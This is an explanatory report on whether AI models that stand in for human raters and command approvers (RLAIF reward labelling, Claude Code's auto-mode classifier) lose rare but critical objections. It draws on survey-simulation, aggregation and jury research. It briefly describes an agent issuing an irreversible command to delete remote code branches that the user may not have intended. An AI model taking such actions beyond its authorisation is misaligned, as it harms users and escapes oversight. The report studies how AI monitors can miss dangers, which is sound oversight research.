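# Do AI models standing in for human overseers lose rare but critical objections?

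## What is replaced when an AI model stands in for a human overseer

Human oversight of AI means that people check what AI models write or do, and step in when something is wrong. Much of this work is routine, such as marking the better of two chatbot answers, or reading and approving a command that a software agent is about to run. Since 2022 developers have given a growing share of it to AI models. A model that does the work of a human rater, reviewer or approver is a *simulated overseer*. An *objection* is any act by which a human or simulated overseer stops, rejects, corrects or marks down what it reviews. Most of what overseers review deserves no objection. The worry is about losing the few objections that are needed, especially *critical objections*, whose loss would let through serious or irreversible harm.

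### Rating outputs and approving actions

A rater works while a model is still in training. In an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a user asks a chatbot for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One answer names a hacking tool. Another declines and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The rater marks the second answer as better, which is an objection to the first. This objection has an effect only later, when the developer trains a model on it.

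An approver works while a model is in use. AI agents are models that can run commands, change files and send data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An attentive approver would refuse, and must do so before the command runs because nobody can undo the deletion. Since August 2026, an AI classifier has made these decisions by default for individual and team subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar mode.

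The rating job is part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and training pushed GPT-3 towards answers with higher scores. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion on an unusual verdict. Ouyang and colleagues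 doubted that the average preference is always the right target, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group.

Even in RLHF, a reward model trained on people's earlier comparisons scores the answers in the final step. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model makes the comparisons too. Bai and colleagues, who introduced RLAIF at Anthropic, wrote a list of about ten principles that they called a constitution. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers, then had it produce two answers to each of many prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. A model then answered a multiple-choice question about which of the two was better according to a given principle. They used those choices to help train a reward model, and the rest of the process followed RLHF. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, but none for harm.

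The results were good enough for the method to spread. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models at Google with AI feedback and with human feedback, then asked people to judge them. The judges liked the two equally for summaries and helpful conversation. In a test of risky conversations, they rated 88 percent of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, against 76 percent for the RLHF model. AI feedback is also much cheaper, at less than a cent per comparison in 2026 against a dollar or more for a human one, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

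Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise means errors that vary from label to label and tend to cancel out over many labels, while bias means the same error repeated. If an AI rater overlooks some kind of harm, it is likely to overlook it throughout the data. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that mixing in a few human labels does not in general correct this. Developers have not dropped human raters, however. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to rank possible responses for training, but Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 still lists preference selection among the tasks of paid crowd workers.

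### Playing a person, predicting people, applying a rule

"Standing in for a human" can mean at least three different things, and the research on each has grown up somewhat separately.

A model can play a person from a description. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) gives a model a description of a persona, an instruction to reflect it faithfully and a multiple-choice question, and the model answers as that person would. Repeating this with many descriptions simulates a population. In a simulated panel of overseers, the model would play a nurse, a retired accountant and several hundred others, and say whether each would object to the same chatbot answer.

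A model can also predict what people would decide without pretending to be any of them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes this distinction between prompting the model as a subject and prompting it as an expert, and recommends a shift towards expert prompts. The prediction can be a single best guess or a whole distribution, such as "4 percent would refuse". A reward model is also a predictor, because it is trained to predict the choice a human labeller would make.

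A model can instead apply a written rule. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code applies more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and a short list of exceptions. The raters in *Constitutional AI* work from principles. Neither has to match the answer of any particular person. Real systems mix the roles, though. The Claude Code classifier must also judge whether the user has authorised an action, which is partly a guess about what one person would agree to.

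Evidence about one of these roles may not apply to another, because each needs a different amount of variation in its replies. A panel of simulated people is meant to show how answers vary, so it fails if a thousand personas all give the same one. A predictor can report in a single reply that 4 percent of people would object, so its own replies need not vary. A rule-applier should return the same verdict every time for the same command, but that consistency doesn't show whether it stops dangerous commands.

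A model can give different results for the same question depending on whether researchers read the probability it assigns to each answer option or ask it to write out percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written percentages, citing earlier work in which option probabilities were far more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is, and written percentages came closer. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* cites a test that found written percentages "wildly inaccurate". *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often the two methods disagree about a group's most likely answer to a question. If the two methods can conflict for one model on one survey question, a survey result is weak evidence about a classifier that checks commands against a list.

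### Recall, miss rate and false alarm rate

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous actions | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer objects | 8 | 20 |
| Overseer approves | 2 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 |

*Recall* is the share of cases deserving an objection that receive one, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The *miss rate* is the remaining 20 percent. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases to which the overseer objects, here 20 of 990, or about 2 percent. Engineers often call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false alarm rate the false-positive rate. The same measures apply to the rating job, where objecting means marking an answer down.

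Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer when dangerous actions are this rare. The overseer in the table judges 978 of the 1,000 actions correctly, while one who approves everything without looking judges 990 correctly and has a recall of zero. Recall alone is also inadequate, because an overseer who blocks everything never misses a dangerous action. Anthropic notes that misses and false alarms trade off in practice for its own classifier, so a recall figure means little without the false alarm rate. With only 10 dangerous actions, one extra miss lowers recall by ten percentage points.

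### The worry, premise by premise

The case for thinking that simulated overseers lose rare but critical objections runs as follows.

1. Simulated respondents vary less than people do.
2. Rare objections lie in the variation that is lost.
3. Simulated overseers share this defect.
4. Human overseers would have made those objections.
5. So replacing the humans loses the objections, and training on the result makes the loss lasting.

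The conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false. An AI approver might miss dangerous commands because it misreads them, which has nothing to do with how widely survey answers vary. In that case, the survey research would not be evidence for the conclusion, and making the answers more varied would not fix the problem.

Surveys can test premise 1 directly. Researchers have many times put the same questions to people and to models and compared the *spread* of the answers, usually as a standard deviation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), for example, found that in one large dataset the typical simulated spread was 0.63 of the human one. Comparing averages is not enough. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found, using purchases of instant noodles, that a model can match the human average well and still get the distribution wrong.

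To test whether a simulation loses rare objections, one has to count the objections, case by case, in the human and the simulated answers, because a smaller standard deviation does not show which answers went missing. Suppose 100 reviewers score an output from 1 to 5, where 1 is an objection, and five give it a 1, 45 a 4 and 50 a 5. The standard deviation is about 0.91. If a simulation returns five 1s and ninety-five 4s, the standard deviation falls to about 0.65, but all five objections remain and only a harmless difference between satisfied reviewers is lost. If the simulation returns fifty 4s and fifty 5s, the standard deviation is 0.5 and there are no objections. It also matters whether an objection is rare because few people would raise it or because few cases call for it, since in the second situation careful reviewers may hardly vary.

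Premise 3 extends the claim from survey respondents to overseers, which survey data alone cannot support. Testing it requires giving AI raters or approvers the same material as competent people and comparing their objections. Developers have often used weaker tests. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies validated AI judges mainly by how well their scores correlated with human ones. A judge's scores can correlate well overall even if it misses the few cases that matter. The researchers also note that AI annotators tend to agree with each other more than people do, which is at least the pattern premise 3 predicts.

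Direct comparisons do not all point the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the human committee that marks the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The model gave AI-written papers higher scores than the committee did and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had raised. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks, found the opposite error. Some AI overseers rejected correct work when it came with elaborate records of procedure, though the records did not make them miss more errors. Neither study measured spread, but the results make it hard to assume that a checker must fail in the same way as a simulated respondent.

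Premise 4 is about people, and regulation relies on it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring people who can detect and address anomalies to oversee high-risk AI systems. Yet *LAAF* (2026) cites repeated warnings in earlier research that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads smoothly enough. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of careless review. A better test is to plant a known danger among routine cases and count how many people stop it. When Anthropic did this in a study, paid testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The premise may hold for a specialist who reads every line but not for a tired user on the fiftieth prompt, though both count as human overseers.

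When an approver misses an objection, one harmful action goes through, but an objection missing from training data can shape the reward model and, through it, every answer the finished model gives. The effect may also reach later models, since Anthropic says that Claude's rankings can help train later versions of Claude, which may in turn rank the next set of answers. To test this, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether people or an AI model supplied the comparisons, then compare them on cases where a rare objection should have made a difference. Lee and colleagues trained such pairs, but they compared overall preference and overall harmlessness, and a failure in one case out of a thousand would barely change either figure.

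## What makes an objection rare, and when it counts

According to premise 2, rare objections are part of the variation that simulated respondents lose. Whether this is true depends on why an objection is rare. An objection is *rare across people* if only a few reviewers would raise it about a given case. It is *rare across cases* if most careful reviewers would raise it, but only about a few of the cases they see.

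Premise 2 is false for objections that nearly all careful reviewers would raise to a rare action. Suppose a programming agent issues a command to wipe a company's only backup once in 10,000 actions, and 99 of 100 careful reviewers would refuse it. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the standard deviation of their verdicts on this command is about 0.10, so a simulation of the reviewers could lose very little variation. A hundred identical reviewers would stop the command every time if their shared verdict was right. If they approved it, they would have misread the command or lacked some context, and making them more varied would be an indirect fix.

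Suppose that only 5 of 100 reviewers would object to something. The standard deviation is about 0.22, and without those five objections it would be zero. A hundred identical reviewers must either all object or all approve, and a simulation that settles on the most common answer will have them all approve, so premise 2 holds in this case.

### Facts, insults, tastes and mistakes

An objection isn't necessarily worth keeping just because few people would raise it. Suppose nineteen of twenty reviewers would let an agent switch off an old server, but the twentieth knows that a hospital's night shift still uses it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, give a similar but harmless example. Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because they know it as a large historic city there. The minority who disagree probably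 also know that the capital is Harrisburg. Once a reviewer explains an objection of this sort, it stops being rare, because the others can check the fact and most of them will change their verdict.

An insult that only its targets recognise is a harder case, because explaining it may not persuade everyone. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a text demeans that group, since they would bear the harm and tend to know most about it. They also point out that a text may be offensive to some people and not to others, in which case the majority is not mistaken about a fact. If members of the group make up 5 percent of the available reviewers, a random panel of three will include none of them 86 percent of the time. Human panels can therefore lose these objections too, and the obvious remedy is to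 choose the reviewers instead of drawing them at random.

Other rare objections matter much less. A rater who marks down every answer containing an exclamation mark is sincere and consistent, and may be the only one who minds. But unlike with the insult, a developer can ignore this preference without much harm to anyone. Some lone objections are mistakes, where the rater misread the case or clicked the wrong button.

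Asking annotators to explain their labels is one way to tell mistakes from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written it. The researchers counted a label as a mistake if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason. This removed 129 of 878 labels, but the pairs still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so much of the disagreement was real.

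In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at posts that some raters had called hateful and others merely offensive. The raters had highlighted the words behind their verdicts. In 58 percent of the pairs who disagreed, the two raters shared more than half of their highlighted words, which suggests that they saw the same thing but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. With only three raters per post, the researchers could not rule out that one of the two had misread the post.

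Neither method would work on verdicts alone, since a lone "no" looks the same whether the reviewer gave it because of the hospital server or by accident. A retraction also doesn't prove that the objection was mistaken, because a reviewer who was right may back down after seeing that the others disagree.

### What voting does to a 5 percent objection

An *aggregation rule* turns several reviewers' verdicts into one. Suppose an output deserves an objection that 5 percent of reviewers would raise, and a developer picks three reviewers at random who work independently. All three approve 85.7 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so at least one objects 14.3 percent of the time. At least two object only 0.7 percent of the time.

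The last column of the table instead covers an acceptable output that each reviewer would mistakenly object to 2 percent of the time.

| Reviewers | At least one objects | A majority objects | At least one objects to an acceptable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64% | less than one in a billion | 33% |

Under majority vote, adding reviewers makes a rare objection even less likely to prevail. These figures assume human reviewers with their natural variation, so a developer who replaces a human majority vote with a simulated one loses almost no additional rare objections, because the human vote had already discarded them. With a single rater per comparison, as in most of the data OpenAI used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, the objection has a 5 percent chance of being recorded.

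Averaging scores can also hide a rare objection. If nineteen reviewers give an output 5 out of 5 and one gives it a 1 because it is dangerous, the average is 4.8. That output then ranks above one that all twenty reviewers find decent and give a 4.

A rule that lets any single objection stop an output keeps far more of the rare objections, but with twenty reviewers it also stops a third of the acceptable outputs. Requiring two objections cuts that to 6 percent, but it also lowers the share of outputs correctly stopped from 64 percent of those that should be to 26 percent. All these figures assume that reviewers err independently, and copies of one AI model may not.

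### Why the share of objectors is not the chance that they are right

Knowing that 5 percent of reviewers object isn't enough to work out the chance that something is wrong. Prelec and colleagues show this by constructing two yes-or-no questions for perfectly rational voters. On both, two thirds vote yes and are 67 percent confident, while one third vote no and are 83 percent confident, yet the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. The questions differ in how people would have voted if the truth had been otherwise, which can't be worked out from the votes or the stated confidence.

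Their remedy is to ask people to predict the vote as well, and then to choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The predicted vote for Philadelphia is therefore higher than the actual vote, and the method chooses "no". Over 490 questions it made 21 percent fewer errors than majority vote. Minorities can be "wildly off-bat", as Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, so the method doesn't justify trusting them in general. It relies on better-informed people knowing that others lack their information.

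One of the experiments is relevant to dangers that are rare across cases. Art professionals estimated the prices of 90 artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are uncommon and leaned towards low prices for that reason, so the vote counted the same knowledge once for each person. The researchers' method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent. Reviewers who all know that nearly every command is safe could outvote a correct alarm in the same way, although the experiment did not test command review.

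How much an objection tells you depends on how often reviewers object for no good reason. Suppose that one case in 100 deserves an objection, that 5 percent of reviewers object to a deserving case, and that each reviewer mistakenly objects to 2 percent of acceptable cases. In the earlier panel of twenty, at least one reviewer objects in 64 percent of deserving cases and 33 percent of acceptable ones. Because acceptable cases are far more common, only about 1.9 percent of the cases that draw an objection deserve it. If the rate of mistaken objections fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent and nothing else changed, that share would rise to about 25 percent.

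In the insult example, the share of people who object may just be an estimate of how many people the text would hurt, not evidence about some further fact.

### How likely harm must be before it is worth objecting

Whether a 1.9 percent chance of harm is enough to stop an action depends on how bad it would be to allow a harmful action compared with stopping a harmless one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general problem of making decisions when some errors are worse than others.

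Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, c the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a miss. Objecting costs c if the action was in fact safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Approving costs L if the action was harmful, so its expected cost is p × L. Objecting is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for stopping an action is a 1 percent chance of harm. An action with an 8 percent chance of causing harm is well above that threshold, even though it is much more likely to be safe. If c is the loss from a false alarm, approving the action has an expected loss of 0.08 × 99c, or about 7.9c, compared with 0.92c for stopping it. The panel's 1.9 percent is also above the threshold.

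The formula assumes that a stopped action does no harm, that correct decisions have no downside, and that somebody has estimated p accurately, which is hard for events that almost never happen. The value of c also varies. If objecting only means pausing to ask the user, c might be a tenth of what it was, and the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent. But a user who gets such questions all day may stop reading them, so unnecessary questions can make later ones less effective.

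### The likeliest verdict and the sampled one

A language model produces a verdict by assigning a probability to each possible reply. Suppose it gives "object" 5 percent and "approve" 95 percent. A developer who always takes the most likely reply will never see an objection, however many copies of the model are on the panel. If the developer instead draws twenty replies at random according to those probabilities, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one objection, the same as with the human panel. Because the model is the same in both cases, uniform verdicts don't prove that it lacks the information behind the rare objection.

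In practice, drawing replies at random may not recover the objection. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o five options and told it to pick them 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time. In 200 separate calls it picked the first option every time, although the 5 percent option should have come up about ten times. The model's probabilities were so lopsided that the randomness settings available to developers could not correct them. In OLMo-2, an openly documented family of models, the problem grew with each stage of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

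GPT-4o was almost exactly right when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply. This was a weak test of knowledge because the prompt contained the percentages, but Jang and colleagues also tried 100 real survey questions without supplying the answers. GPT-4o's written distributions were off by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, compared with 0.46 when it answered as a hundred different people. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported this kind of gap, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds it in most general-purpose models.

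The gap may depend on the kind of model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three raw models with the assistants built from them, on 59 questions about the economy. The raw models were better at playing individual respondents, while the assistants were generally better at describing the distribution of answers. So a developer who asks an assistant to play a hundred reviewers may miss an objection that the same assistant would have reported if asked what share of reviewers would object.

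Similar evidence exists for AI judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score chatbot answers from 1 to 9 and checked which answer people had preferred. The average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also tried a cautious rule that gives an answer a low score if the model puts even a 1 percent probability on a score that low. In the four comparisons they report for judges that gave no explanation, this rule beat the most likely score but not the average. These tests measure ordinary preferences, so they don't show that the cautious rule catches dangerous answers. Having the judge write an explanation before scoring usually made the average less accurate, because it concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores.

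*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the whole distributions from a panel of AI judges before computing a score, because reducing each judge to a single number first throws away uncertainty and disagreement.

Drawing verdicts at random suits a developer who wants to imitate a panel, but it is a poor way to decide whether a command should run. If a model estimates an 8 percent chance of harm, taking the most likely verdict approves the command every time, drawing at random approves it 92 percent of the time, and applying the 1 percent threshold blocks it every time.

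### When reviewers talk to each other

The reviewers so far have voted without speaking, but in a discussion one objection can change the other verdicts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the facts so that the best candidate stood out only once the members pooled what they knew. When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, 7 percent of groups chose the best one. When they initially disagreed but nobody favoured the best candidate, 26 percent did. When one member favoured the best candidate from the start, 62 percent did.

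The rise from 7 to 26 percent is the surprising one, because every opinion in those groups was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for longer and brought up more of the facts. Even a mistaken objection can therefore be useful, because it can prompt someone else to mention the hospital server. This can't happen when separate verdicts are simply tallied. But disagreement doesn't always help. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues set out to improve on, found no benefit.

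Discussion can also silence an objection, even when every member has a veto. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in 367 American criminal trials. In 38 percent of the juries, at least one juror, and most often just one or two, would privately have decided the case differently. Of 351 such jurors, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out, leaving the jury without a verdict. Some of the 269 may have been recalling what they thought before the discussion persuaded them, so the number of silenced objections is probably lower.

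*How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result from a computer simulation in which some jurors hold evidence that others lack. Juries that had to be unanimous reached the correct verdict more often than juries that decided by majority. But the simulated jurors change their minds only when they hear new evidence, never just to finish deliberating, and in the basic version they hear everything that anyone shares.

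Appointing a devil's advocate improves group decisions, according to reviews cited by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, but real dissent seems to work better. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that a sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

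These findings are about how people influence people and may not carry over to AI models. But one difference between real and assigned dissent applies to any reviewer. If a reviewer usually approves commands, a refusal is itself evidence that something is wrong. A model told to argue against every command will also object to safe ones, so its objection is only as good as the reasons it gives. If it has no information about the night shift, it won't cite the hospital server as a reason.

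## How much less simulated survey respondents vary than people

Premise 1 is true in most direct comparisons. Simulated respondents vary less than the people they stand in for, often by a third to a half. The main exception comes from the data of an early and influential study, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey, described each one to the language model GPT-3 and had it answer as that person. These simulated respondents, which they called *silicon samples*, reproduced many of the patterns in the real answers.

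Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared models' opinions with those of 60 American demographic groups and found them closer to some groups than to others. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the ANES, but they varied less. The relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions also often differed from the real ones, and some were reversed.

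### Digital twins built from 500 answers

One possible explanation is that a short persona contains too little information about a person. A *digital twin* simulates one particular person using much more information. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether this helps, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers in full and told it to answer as that person. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and asked the twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 preregistered outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

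The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. A twin that answers 6 on a 7-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person. With 14 demographic facts it scored 0.746, so the person's other answers added almost nothing.

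Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who also do. A perfect correlation is 1, and the twins averaged 0.197, which is low but better than the 0.145 for demographic facts alone. Even perfectly correlated twins can give wrong answers. If two people answer 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5, the correlation is 1, but both twins are off by a point.

The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Giving GPT-4.1 five hundred of a person's answers changed its responses, but they stayed closer to what it answered with no personal information than to that person's own answers.

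The twins' answers varied too little, and their average was also off. Twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts and saw online targeting as less of an intrusion on their privacy. Across all outcomes, the average of the whole twin panel estimated the human average about as well as a sample of ten real people would. A panel of overseers with the same leanings would object too rarely to some uses of technology, and making their answers more varied would only partly fix that, because the average would still be wrong.

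### Splitting an answer into its parts

A score of 0.748 is hard to interpret because a guess near the average is roughly right for most people. *Item-Mean Surrogates*, published in August 2026, deals with this by splitting each answer into parts.

Suppose people give a chatbot answer 70 points out of 100 on average, and one reviewer gives it 40. The item mean is 70 and the reviewer's deviation is −30. If the reviewer would average 45 over many repetitions, −25 of the deviation is stable and −5 is noise. If this reviewer also scores everything about 5 points lower than other people do, −5 of the stable part is general strictness and the remaining −20 is a reaction to this particular answer. An objection that few people raise, such as the one about the hospital server, shows up mostly in that last part.

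To measure each part, the researchers used 49 questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, roughly four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8 percent of the variance in people's deviations from the average, general tendencies to answer high or low made up 6.4 percent, and stable reactions to particular questions made up 54.8 percent. The simulated answers recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of it, which shows that much of it is predictable.

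The researchers also tested a predictor with no spread, which gave everyone the average answer of the other participants. It was more accurate than the simulations in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. A developer replacing human reviewers could not use this predictor, because it needs human answers to the same question. But its accuracy shows that a good accuracy score is little evidence that a simulation can tell people apart. Of 52 papers that had used simulated answers, 35 had checked only the averages.

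The table gives the typical ratio of simulated to human spread in each dataset. The fourth column illustrates how often simulated respondents would give an extreme answer that 5 percent of people give. It assumes that answers follow a bell curve and shrink evenly towards an unchanged average.

| Data | Model | Spread ratio | What 5% becomes | Variance in people's deviations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
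| Columbia's 19 studies | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Earlier survey of the same pool of people | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| 210 social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.04% | 1.8% |
| 2016 ANES | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 4.8% | 10.8% |

Losing a third of the spread could therefore remove nine tenths of the extreme answers. But real simulations don't narrow the spread evenly. When the researchers artificially narrowed the human answers, the lopsidedness of each question's answers still correlated 0.75 with the original. For the simulated answers, the correlation was 0.40, so their shape had changed too, and the number of lost objections could be higher or lower than in the table.

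The GPT-4.1 and Qwen predictions also come from runs that always took the model's most likely reply, which in itself reduces variation. That can't fully explain the narrow spread, because Peng and colleagues sampled their twins' replies with some randomness and still found too little variation.

The 0.99 for the ANES probably arose because Argyle and colleagues had given GPT-3 each person's real answers to the other survey questions, which already contained much of the human variation. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) repeated the exercise with models that saw only their own earlier answers. A simple classifier could then tell the simulated respondents from the real ones more than 99 percent of the time.

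### More spread in the wrong places

For two of the four datasets, the researchers could compare a model fine-tuned on human answers, meaning trained further on them, with its untuned version. In the Columbia data, fine-tuning raised the spread of the model's answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human level, but the model captured less of how individuals reacted to particular questions. The question-specific reactions it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent of the variance in people's deviations. In the other dataset, they fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percent.

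How much this matters for oversight depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. If the developer only counts how many simulated reviewers object to an output, it makes no difference which ones object. It does matter if a persona stands for a particular user whose consent the agent needs, or if the developer chose the reviewers for what they know.

More seriously, fine-tuning also made the averages worse. In the Columbia data, the correlation between simulated and human item means fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and the typical gap between them rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. Suppose 5 of 100 people object to output A and none to output B. A simulation with no objections to A and five to B has the same average spread as the people, but it misses the objections to A. Nobody has shown that fine-tuned overseers make this mistake, but checking the spread would not reveal it.

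### Minority answers that disappear

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) looked directly at what happens to minority answers. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 ANES, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They described 395 kinds of people to the models by sex, race, education and religion, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

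On abortion, one answer had more than 95 percent support in 40 percent of the real groups and in 80 percent of the groups that GPT-4 simulated. On immigration, one answer had that much support in 30 percent of the real groups and in close to 100 percent of those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. Yet 45 percent of the real respondents chose something other than the most popular answer. The true contrast is probably larger, because the real groups averaged only about 16 people and a group of one is always unanimous. On the other hand, probabilities read in this way tend to be more concentrated than the percentages a model writes out.

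The most common answer also depended on how much the description contained. When the prompt gave GPT-4 only a persona's sex, the most common answer on abortion was that the law should always allow it. When the prompt added race, education and religion, the most common answer overall was that the law should allow it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. A small change to the personas could flip nearly every verdict at once in a simulated panel this uniform.

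A reviewer who answers "don't know" can pass the case to someone else, so this rare answer matters in oversight. Verasight (2025), a firm that sells surveys of real people, compared several models with a real poll. About 3 percent of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Errors were also larger for smaller groups, reaching 30 percentage points for Pacific Islanders.

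Staff of security operations centres, who review alarms about possible attacks on computer networks, are perhaps the survey participants most like overseers. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six of them about the use of AI in their work, then had six models play the same six people ten times each. The real experts gave varied and sometimes conflicting answers. The simulated ones tended towards moderate answers that resembled generic best practice, even though the prompt asked for diverse viewpoints.

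This evidence is suggestive but weak. It rests on the researchers' reading of the answers, and the comparison included only six humans. The researchers also combined the ten runs by taking the most common or the middle answer, which would discard an unusual reply that came up once or twice. The questions were about tools and workplaces, so the experts never judged an actual alarm.

### Why the answers narrow

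Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to give the likeliest answer because it pays. Suppose a share p of a group holds opinion A, the rest hold B, and a model answers A with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member of the group is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

The chance of a match changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1, which is positive whenever A is the majority view, so the best policy is to answer A every time. If 60 percent of people hold A, that policy matches 60 percent of them, while answering A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time matches only 52 percent. With more than two opinions, the best policy is still to give the most common one every time.

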